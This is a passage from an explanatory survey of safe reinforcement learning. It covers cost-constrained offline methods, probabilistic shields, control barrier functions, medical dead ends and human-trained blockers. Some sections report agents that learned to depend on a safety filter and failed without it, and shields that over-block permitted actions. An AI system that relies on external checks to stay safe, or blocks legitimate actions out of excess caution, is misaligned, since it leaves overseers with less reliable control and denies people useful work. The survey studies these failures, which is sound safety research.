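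A common complaint about such methods is that they are too pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this pessimism by following several consecutive recorded steps before relying on an estimate. This keeps the values closer to those of the recorded behaviour. Their method beat single-step methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark that has no cost signal separate from the reward.

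### Offline methods with a cost budget

The methods above treat harm as part of the reward. If the log records cost separately, designers can also set a cost budget. One approach adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline learner. Another, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), uses a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier ones. *CORMA* (2026) describes CDT as training on recorded episodes in which each step is labelled with the reward and cost still to come. At release, the designers enter the return they want and the cost they will allow, and the network predicts actions that match those values.

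A third approach is to learn which states make a violation unavoidable. FISOR and the newer FOCAL train a "hazard critic" to estimate the worst future violation if the agent acts as safely as it can. Training then raises reward in states where the critic estimates that the agent can still avoid every violation, and reduces the violation in all other states. The critic learns only from recorded actions, so it doesn't rely on guesses about unrecorded ones. Before each move, FOCAL also generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic rates as unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest.

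DSRL has 38 tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. They come from three existing simulators, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In November 2026, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues), which introduced FOCAL, compared eight methods on 26 of the tasks. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst episode in the log and 1 matches the best.

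| Method | How it limits cost | Tasks within limit (of 26) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | It doesn't | 0 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | Lagrange multiplier | 1 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | Controls how often the policy visits each situation | 2 | 0.50 |
| CDT | Takes the allowed cost as an input | 10 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 12 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | Generates actions like the recorded ones, favouring those with high estimated value | 15 | 0.51 |
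| FISOR | Hazard critic | 26 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Hazard critic | 26 | 0.46 |

CPQ's 12 successes are less impressive because its reward was zero or negative on all of them. The limits were strict, at half the lowest of the usual DSRL limits listed in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The two perfect scores are averages over three training runs, and a single run can still fail. On one navigation task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 of the limit with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three runs must have reached nearly twice the limit.

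*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) found that a much simpler method does well under looser limits. Haroon and Fleming discarded every recorded episode that went over budget and trained the agent to imitate the rest, which kept the average cost within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks. CDT stayed within budget on five tasks, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two, although all three use the cost at every step.

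Filtering needs a label for each episode. Haroon and Fleming's own method learns to score episodes from comparisons of short clips, in which a labeller says only which clip looks safer. It selects episodes by score and checks the selection against 200 labelled episodes. It then either certifies that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe or issues no certificate. This method also kept 12 of 15 tasks within budget, and it issued certificates for four tasks. CDT, retrained on certified selections from those four tasks, stayed within budget in all 36 runs.

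A policy trained on a log without violations can still commit them. On a swimming task with a budget of 20, the policy cloned from only safe episodes had an average cost of 37. On two other tasks, none of the methods stayed within budget. Pooled over all 15 tasks, the cloned policy's chance of going over budget in an episode was about 24%.

*DexDICE* (2026), another imitation method, needs even fewer labels. It uses ten high-reward episodes, ten safe ones and the unlabelled rest of the log, and it met the cost constraint on 31 of 38 tasks.

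### Using known unsafe states

If the designers specify that contact with a person is a violation, slow passes can also provide evidence about fast ones. Suppose that on 1,000 of the 100,000 passes, someone was so close beyond the corner that a fast robot could not have stopped in time. The designers can then estimate the risk of cutting the corner at 1%, with a margin of about 0.06 percentage points at two standard errors. The single collision would give a far less precise estimate. The designers need to know the robot's braking distance for this calculation, and they must assume that people step out equally often whatever its speed.

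Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a log in a more general way. Their method, from May 2026, needs a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. It estimates the transition probabilities from the log and puts a margin of error around each:

> η = √(log(2/δ) / (2*N*))

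*N* is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ is the allowed chance that this one interval is wrong. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, and permits an action only if the resulting chance of a violation is at most a threshold θ. (The next section explains how to compute a shield.)

For the robot, suppose the map has 1,000 possible transitions and the designers want 90% confidence in all of them at once, so δ is 0.0001. The margin is then 22 percentage points for the 100 fast passes and 0.7 points for the 99,900 slow ones. A threshold of 1% would block cutting and permit slowing down. But showing from the log alone that the risk of slow passes is below 0.01% would take about 500 million of them. If the engineers know that a slow robot always stops in time, the map can rule out the harmful transition, and the method then gives it a probability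 of exactly zero. The method counts each action separately, so it doesn't use slow passes as evidence about fast ones.

Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with SPIBB, an offline method that copies the earlier policy wherever the log has too few examples and improves on it elsewhere. SPIBB alone is only as safe as the policy it copies, but with the shield it copies a version of that policy without the unsafe actions.

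Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four small simulated tasks. With little data, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the largest task at about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

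The guarantee has several limits. In three of the four tasks, θ was 20%, far above what a hospital could accept. The shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so the total risk over a long series of permitted actions can be much higher than θ. If no action meets the threshold, the practical version permits those closest to it. On an icy grid with holes, small datasets produced a policy that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Larger datasets have narrower margins, so a fixed θ permits more actions as data accumulates. This made the shielded copy of the earlier policy perform worse on some tasks.

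### Dead ends in sepsis records

Hospital treatment records, unlike the robot's log, contain many bad outcomes, but nobody may experiment on patients to find better treatments. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) therefore use records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to learn which treatments to avoid. A medical dead end is an irrecoverable state, one from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

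Their method works as follows:

1. One network condenses a patient's measurements and treatments so far into a state.
2. A second network learns values *Q*_D from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The negative of *Q*_D is then the lowest possible probability of death after a treatment, assuming the best care from then on.
3. A third network learns values *Q*_R from a reward of +1 when a patient recovers. It serves as a check, because a true dead end should have a low value here too.
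4. The method flags a state or treatment when both values fall below chosen thresholds.

If a treatment leads to a dead end 60% of the time, and otherwise to a state where the best care still leaves a 10% risk of death, the lowest possible probability of death is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is "secure" if it chooses each treatment with a probability of at most 1 + *Q*_D, which is 36% here. The limit is zero for a treatment that always leads to a dead end. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the best treatment, so it requires less of the data than finding the best policy would.

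The networks estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. They also detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors visibly intervened. Value learning tends to overestimate, so this method raises fewer false alarms but misses more dead ends. These results come from past records, so they do not show that following the warnings would have saved anyone.

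### Data-centre cooling

Cooling plants suit offline learning better because their logs record how close the system was to unsafe conditions at every moment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) argues against letting an agent learn on the live system, because learning may take a long time and trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down. The researchers fitted models of air temperature, humidity and cooling power to recorded data, trained the agent on those models, and then connected it to the real plant.

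Zhan and colleagues (2025) deployed an agent trained by offline reinforcement learning in a production data centre. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), they reported energy savings of 14–21%.

A plant can save that much energy without moving far from its recorded behaviour. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running fans 5% slower saves about 14% of their energy, and 7.5% slower saves about 21%. A normal log probably includes many periods with fans at those speeds. It also has plenty of near misses. If a sensor records the temperature every minute and the air is within one degree of its limit 2% of the time, a year's log holds about 10,500 such readings. Designers can set the cost function to start at that warning level, which gives the agent far more examples to learn from than the single collision in the robot's log.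 But if no cooling unit failed while the log was recorded, the log can't show how the new settings would cope with a failure.

### Judging a new policy from old data

Before releasing a policy, designers want to estimate its violation rate from the log, which is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method is importance sampling, as in the previous section, but each weight is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the old policy's.

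For a robot that always cuts the corner, each fast pass gets a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000 and each slow pass a weight of zero. The estimated collision rate is 1,000 × *k*/100,000, where *k* is the number of collisions at speed in the log. This is 0% with no collisions, 1% with one and 2% with two, so a single collision can change the estimate substantially.

Estimates are less precise for longer sequences because the weights multiply. Suppose a shift has 20 decisions with two options each, the drivers chose evenly between them, and the new policy prefers one option 90% of the time. The variance of the weights grows by a factor of about 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per decision, or about 20,000 over the shift. A log of 100,000 shifts therefore gives an estimate about as precise as five shifts of direct testing would. If the new policy preferred one option 60% of the time, the factor would be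 1.04 per decision, and the log would be equivalent to about 46,000 shifts of direct testing.

Designers can reduce the variance by using a learned value function instead, but its errors then bias the result. One option is Kumar and colleagues' objective, which is designed to underestimate a policy's value. A cautious estimate of costs should err on the high side. FOCAL, for example, trains two hazard critics and uses the higher of their estimates.

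Hidden causes are a more serious problem, because more data doesn't help. Suppose the corridor beyond the corner is busy on 10% of passes, and a fast robot hits someone on 10% of the busy ones. A robot that always cut the corner at speed would cause a collision on 1% of passes. But if the drivers had a mirror and cut the corner only when the corridor was clear, the log would contain no collisions at speed, even after a million fast passes. Unless the log includes what was in the mirror, every method that relies on recorded outcomes will rate cutting the corner as safe.

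In medicine, the bias can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose 100 patients have a 10% risk of death, another 100 have a 50% risk, and a drug cuts either risk by a fifth. If doctors give it to 20 of the lower-risk patients and 80 of the higher-risk ones, about 34% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients. If the records leave out some of what doctors saw, some of the 12% of treatments that Fatemi and colleagues flagged could be good treatments that look harmful for this reason.

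The best remedy is to record what the decision-makers knew. Where several actions are equally safe, designers can also have the earlier policy choose among them at random, with known probabilities. A hospital could randomize the choice between two open routes, but not the speed at a blind corner, because some speeds are less safe than others.

### Agents that adapt within a few episodes

A policy learned from a log stays fixed after release unless designers continue training it online. In-context reinforcement learning lets a policy adapt without changing the network. Engineers train the network on long histories in which a teacher explores a new task and gets better at it. The trained network then continues this pattern of improvement when given the history of its own recent episodes.

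Kwon, Moeini and colleagues studied a version with cost budgets in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). Their teacher explores more when more of the budget remains. Once it finds the goal or reaches a hidden speed limit, it switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget. The basic student, Safe AD, learns to predict the teacher's actions from the history, the remaining budget and the reward still wanted.

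A second version, A-Lag, also predicts the immediate cost *ĉ* of each action and multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λ*ĉ*). λ is a Lagrange multiplier that adapts between episodes after release, instead of during training. With λ = 1, two equally likely actions with predicted costs of 0 and 1 become 73% and 27% likely.

They tested both on five simulated tasks with layouts or speed limits that were new to the students, and compared them with CDT. The table gives the share of episodes that went over budget.

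| Task | Episodes per test | Safe AD | A-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 50 | 22.9% | 18.0% | 10.8% |
| Point robot, hidden hazards | 20 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 19.5% |
| Car robot, hidden hazards | 20 | 20.7% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
| Two-legged runner, hidden speed limit | 10 | 12.3% | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Four-legged runner, hidden speed limit | 10 | 35.6% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

CDT's low violation rate on the grid is misleading because CDT almost never found the goal. A-Lag's 16.4% on the car task means that about three of the 20 episodes in each new layout went over budget. These are effectively training-time violations, since the agent is still learning the layout. But A-Lag's violation rate fell after the first episode on every task.

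Going over budget less often did not always mean less harm. On the four-legged task, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 units of cost each time, compared with six for Safe AD, so the average excess was the same. A-Lag also earned 18% less reward. It predicts only the cost of the next step, so it cannot detect an irrecoverable state until a violation is one step away.

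The range of situations in these histories also matters. On the grid task, when the teacher always started with the largest budget, its histories covered fewer than half of the combinations of remaining budget and future reward that appeared when the starting budget varied. Students trained on the varied histories earned more reward on that task and went over budget less often, by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag. On the other tasks, the effect on cost was mixed.

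## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A policy trained on a log can still commit violations, so designers may also want a shield, which blocks unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. With a shield, the delivery robot could learn in the real corridor without colliding first. To build the shield, the designers have to know what counts as a violation and roughly how actions lead to one.

### Building a shield

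The formal scheme comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It combines a safety rule with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game. At each step the environment does anything the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those states. This prevents immediate violations and also keeps the agent out of states where it could no longer guarantee avoiding one later.

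One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close. The shield doesn't need a model of the heater, because energy use has no bearing on safety. The agent can learn how energy use depends on the water level.

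This shield blocks any action after which the model cannot rule out a violation. A robot among people could hardly move under such a rule, so later shields use probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide software for building them. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the safety rule as a set of violation states, such as contact with a person.
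2. Model the features that matter for the rule, such as the robot's position and speed and where people may be, and leave out the rest.
3. For each state and action, compute the best achievable probability of staying safe.
4. Choose a threshold and block the actions that fall below it.
5. Write a function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model, and connect the shield to the learning algorithm.

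For the third step, let *p*_h(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding a violation for *h* steps if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as safely as it can. It is

> *p*_h(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *p*_(h−1)(*s*′, *a*′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′ and the maximum over the actions *a*′ available there. A violation state counts as 0, and any other state counts as 1 when no steps remain. The computer starts from there and works backwards.

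Suppose the robot is at the entrance to a crowded corridor and can go forward or take a service passage around it. If it goes forward, 80% of the time it finds a clear path and can stay safe from then on. The other 20% of the time it ends up in a crush where even the best action leads to a collision half the time. Going forward is safe with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The service passage leads to such a crush only 2% of the time, so taking it is safe with probability 0.99.

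Designers can set the threshold relative to the safest action. If the threshold is 95% of the best action's probability of staying safe, an action needs a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, so the shield blocks moving forward. At 90%, an action needs only 0.89, so the shield allows it. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer instead use an absolute threshold, which blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and so may block every action.

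Rare harms need much stricter thresholds than these. At the blind corner, where cutting the corner is safe with probability 0.99, a threshold of 95% would let the robot cut it every time. If the hospital tolerates one collision in 1,000 shifts of 20 passes each, the threshold has to be 1 − 1/20,000, or 99.995%. The formula also assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current step, but it may not. If the shield permits a risk of 0.5% at each of 20 corners and the robot takes that risk every time, the risk over the shift is 9.5%.

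The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to choose from a restricted list. If it acts after, it replaces unsafe choices, which works with any algorithm and with a policy that is already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank its actions so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. Either way, it is better to add the shield before training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained under a shield outperformed agents given one only afterwards, because a policy learned without a shield may rely on actions that the shield then blocks.

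Where nobody can write down the rule or the model, designers can train a blocker on human decisions, which the next section covers.

### Control barrier functions

Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state of the model explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces. For robots that move continuously, engineers can use a control barrier function instead. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use one to train a humanoid robot. The function *h* is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For the delivery robot, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter then requires

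> d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

which means that the robot may use up its safety margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. With α = 1 per second, it may approach a person at 2 metres per second when the margin is 2 metres, and at 0.5 metres per second when the margin is 0.5 metres.

If the policy proposes a velocity *v* that breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it:

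> *v* + (−α*h* − *g*·*v*) *g* / |*g*|²

Here *g* is the gradient of *h*, which points in the direction that increases the margin fastest. If the robot proposes moving towards a person at 1.5 metres per second when the margin is 0.5 metres, the filter cuts that speed to 0.5 metres per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The calculation is quick enough to run in thousands of simulations at once.

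A computer applies the filter in discrete steps, and Yang and colleagues prove that this makes little difference if the steps are short. With α = 1 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the robot keeps at least 99% of its margin at each step, minus a small error that shrinks faster than the step length.

The simple version assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. To follow the limit exactly, a robot moving at speed *v* towards someone standing still has to slow down at a rate of α*v*. At 2 metres per second with α = 1, it has to slow by 2 metres per second every second, which is the hardest the delivery robot in the earlier example can brake. With α = 2 it would have to brake twice as hard, so the filter would issue commands that the robot could not carry out. The function also has to allow for people's movement and for people the robot can't see. At a blind corner, the designers could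 measure the margin to the nearest point where someone might appear.

### Comparisons with penalties

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026) compared a learned shield with penalties in a simulated city. The agent had to reach a goal without entering a military zone or, during school hours, driving into pedestrians on the shortest route. It chose among four "options", each of which drove it to the next intersection in a different direction.

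A shield that checks only the next step may let the agent start a drive that ends among pedestrians. Ascari and colleagues therefore train a safety critic to estimate the probability that the whole option will be safe. After each step, the critic's estimate moves towards the product of the probability that the step was safe and the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. Ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 would give an estimate of about 0.90.

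Each training run lasted 500,000 steps. On the larger map, a shield whose critic was trained alongside the policy reduced cumulative violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. The unshielded and Lagrangian agents were the only others that reliably reached the goal. With a critic trained beforehand, there were almost no violations, though this count appears to leave out any that happened while the critic's training data was being collected.

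The table shows how the penalties performed on that map during tuning. The goal was worth 1 point before discounting, and violations are totals per run.

| Method | Setting | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Six sizes from 0.1 to 1.0 | 0 in every case | 139–147 |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.05 | Step size 0.01 | 0.61 | 828 |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.05 | Step size 0.02 (chosen) | 0.60 | 773 |
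| Lagrangian, budget 0.05 | Step size 0.05 | 0.09 | 339 |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.05 | Step size 0.15 | 0 | 211 |

No penalty setting gave both few violations and a good return. The shield cut violations by 83%, from 773 to about 130. The shielded agent reached the goal with about as few violations as the penalised agents that never reached it.

Penalties did better on a smaller map, where the vehicle repeated its previous move 30% of the time whatever the agent chose. Every method learned to reach the goal there. The online shield still had 79% fewer violations than the best fixed penalty, 80% fewer than the Lagrangian method, and 75% fewer than a shield that looked only one step ahead.

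Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors noise-free, which would not hold in a hospital. Their shield also has no threshold. It multiplies the agent's preference for each option by the option's probability of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the crowded-corridor example, an agent that would go forward 80% of the time would still do so 78% of the time with the shield. The method works well when unsafe options are almost certain to cause a violation, but it hardly discourages moderate risks.

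A hard override does not have that weakness. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies run-time assurance, a shield that hands control to a trusted backup controller. The agent chooses a control command and how long to hold it. Before the command takes effect, a formula predicts a critical quantity, such as a drone's tilt, at the end of that interval. If the prediction exceeds a limit, the backup takes over and updates the command at the shortest interval.

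In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone moving in a vertical plane, the shielded agent had no hard violations. A Lagrangian agent that was penalized using the same prediction had a violation rate of up to 35.4% on the drone task at its best point in training, and 59% at the end. The shielded agent also learned to go longer between updates, which was the aim of the task.

The learning algorithm also affects how many violations occur. When Haroon and colleagues switched from DQN to SAC for a harder task with a drone in three dimensions, the Lagrangian agent had no violations either. Their safety proof is narrower than the results suggest. It shows that each backup step brings a simplified model of the system closer to balance by one overall measure, but a single quantity such as tilt could still rise for a while. The proof fails for the three-dimensional drone because the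 backup controller is unstable at the chosen update interval. The shield never had to intervene in those tests, so they do not show what would have happened if it had. Designers should test the backup in the situations where it would take over.

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded agents on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent received a reward of −1 for each fall into the lava. It learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few falls. However, the shields used an exact model generated automatically from the game, and the unshielded agent had no model, so the result reflects the benefit of having that model as well as the benefit of blocking unsafe actions.

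### When the model is unknown

Designers often know what can happen after an action but not how likely each outcome is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a shield for this case. Like Galesloot and colleagues' offline shield, it combines a map of possible transitions with estimated probabilities and margins of error. But the estimates come from the agent's own experience, and the algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield allows it.

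The method was tested on five small simulated tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting. In one task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, the final unshielded policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield the rate was 4%, about the same as the 4.5% for a shield that knew the true probabilities. But the agent with the adaptive shield earned less than half as much reward as the other shielded agent (8.3 against 19.9).

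On most tasks, the adaptive shield also allowed about as few violations during training as the fully informed one. It did not prevent them all, because it started with no data and its estimates improved only as the agent took risks. A hospital could give it initial estimates from a simulator or a log.

*ProSh* doesn't need a map of transitions. It learns a critic that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and gives the agent a risk budget to divide among its possible actions. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield substitutes the safest known action just often enough to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 0.5, the plan's expected cost is 0.8 and the safest action's is 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the shield substitutes the safest action half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

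The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

> 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which was the entire budget in four of the six test tasks. The critic is usually least accurate at the start of training, when the agent also knows least about the danger.

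The test results were better than this bound suggests. In three runs per task, *ProSh* kept its cost within the limit throughout training on two running tasks. On two tasks of circling inside a boundary, it did so after the first few steps. On two tasks of driving to a goal among hazards, its average cost was within the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. A Lagrangian version of the same learning algorithm exceeded the limit on all six tasks.

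### Too much caution

A shield that judges each action separately can block more than a cost budget requires. *ProSh* gives an example with a budget of 0.5 and two actions, in which the best policy within the budget takes each action half the time. A classic shield blocks one of them because taking it every time would exceed the budget. Similarly, a strict shield would block the five cuts per shift that the delivery robot's budget allows. Blocking them seems better at a blind corner, since it adds only a few seconds.

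How far ahead the shield looks also affects its caution. The table gives Brorholt and colleagues' results for the gravity task with different lookaheads.

| Lookahead (steps) | Episodes with a crash | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

With the risk limit fixed at 5%, a longer lookahead makes the shield block more actions because it counts more of the future risk from each one. A short lookahead can miss the danger completely. In another task, the agent picked one of two roads and followed it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road every time. The lookahead should cover the longest delay between a choice and the harm it can cause.

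A robust shield can also keep the agent from gathering the data that would make the shield less cautious. It blocks actions on which there is little data as well as those known to be dangerous. When Brorholt and colleagues limited exploration to permitted actions, the agents eventually stopped trying anything new once they had one acceptable route, and on two of the five tasks they missed better ones. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, a robust shield produced policies no safer than those from an optimistic shield, because it kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

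To fix this, they let the agent ignore the shield on exploratory moves, which make up 5% of the total. This would be reckless in a hospital, where the robot would sometimes round a blind corner at speed just to collect data. The robot's designers could instead measure its braking distances in an empty corridor, count how often people step out while it passes at walking pace, and use both measurements to update the shield's model.

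### States with no safe action

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield can always offer a safe action if the agent starts in a safe state and the model is correct. A real robot can still run out of safe actions if a child runs faster than the model allows, or if a probabilistic shield permits a risky action that leaves no safe way out.

The shield then needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's permits only the least risky actions, and Brorholt and colleagues' permits any action within one percentage point of the safest. Both account for the probability of harm but not its severity. Suppose the robot has an 80% chance of hitting a nurse at full speed if it swerves, and a 90% chance of hitting the nurse at a quarter of that speed if it brakes. Both fallbacks would permit only swerving, although braking would probably injure the nurse less. Designers should rank emergency actions by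 expected harm, or simply have the robot brake.

They should also record how often the shield uses its fallback, because the threshold has no effect then. In Brorholt and colleagues' tests, the robust shield mostly used its fallback until the first update, because every action looked unsafe without data. On the aircraft task, it kept doing so for most of training.

### Dependence on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield never experiences the harm the shield prevents, so it may not learn to avoid that harm itself. Yang and colleagues tested this in a task where the agent steers around obstacles to reach a goal. They trained agents with the barrier filter, with a penalty for proposing moves the filter would change, with both, or with neither. The table shows the share of 1,000 random layouts in which each agent reached the goal.

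| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with no protection. It had probably learned to head for the goal and rely on the filter to steer it around obstacles. Adding the penalty to training fixed most of this problem. An agent trained with only the penalty did almost as well as one trained with both, so the filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training. But the agent trained with both still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

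Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it on real hardware with no filter. It walked round obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a robot trained without these measures caught its feet and stumbled. The demonstration shows that a policy can retain some of what it learned with the filter, but not that a hospital robot would be safe without its shield. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how many ended in a collision.

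Designers therefore have to decide what an agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues say the agent can either receive a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second choice, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield makes them harmless. The researchers recommend keeping the shield on after training in both cases, since even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

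The penalty is usually the better choice because, like the speed penalty described earlier, it lets the agent learn about danger from harmless events, in this case blocked attempts to cut the corner. The penalty can be small because the shield stops the robot from cutting the corner and earning the 5 points for the time saved. Even a penalty of 1 point makes the attempt worse than slowing down. Large penalties can backfire. When Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 points for each override, PPO, the algorithm in several earlier examples, either retreated to the shortest interval or kept triggering the shield.

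An agent penalised for every blocked action also learns the shield's mistakes. If an adaptive shield blocks a harmless shortcut because it lacks data, the agent may keep avoiding the shortcut after the shield starts to allow it. Designers can reduce this problem by penalising only attempts that the data show to be dangerous.

An agent trained this way may seldom need its shield in familiar conditions. On Haroon and colleagues' cart-and-pole task, the shield overrode the best policy on 0.04% of steps. When they reduced the simulated mass by 30% without retraining the policy, the shield overrode it on 13.9% of steps, and the pole still stayed up in every episode. The hospital should therefore leave the shield on after release and count the blocked attempts. If the count rose suddenly, staff would learn before anyone was hurt that conditions had changed.

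## Using human overseers and learned critics where no model exists

People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write down a rule for it. A porter walking beside the delivery robot could stop it from speeding into a crowded junction, even if the designers had no model for computing a shield. But the porter can't walk beside it forever, so the designers need a way to automate the porter's judgement.

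### Training a classifier on a person's decisions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early test of this idea on Atari video games. Their scheme had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed an action that would cause a violation, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty.
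2. The researchers trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have stepped in.
3. The blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Since a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, the threshold for blocking can start so low that the blocker also stops many harmless actions. The researchers then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

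| Game | What counted as a violation | Violations under the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Agents with no oversight committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow learning, although it often replaced the agent's action with another. In Pong, the blocker also stopped every violation by agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where a player can lose a life in many ways, the classifier was unreliable in unfamiliar states. Labelling errors also caused deaths. When the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in about 20,000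 labels and retrained the blocker, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level.

Saunders and colleagues chose violations that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. At a blind corner, however, the robot may no longer be able to avoid a collision by the time the porter sees the nurse, so the porter has to block the decision to speed up several seconds earlier. The porter therefore has to know that the corner is blind, and will also block many cuts that would have done no harm.

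### Why the penalty alone kept failing

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were free to commit violations after the human stage. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score the agents achieved in a game, so a violation was never worth committing. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, which made such a penalty impossible.) These agents committed far fewer violations than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely in any of the three games.

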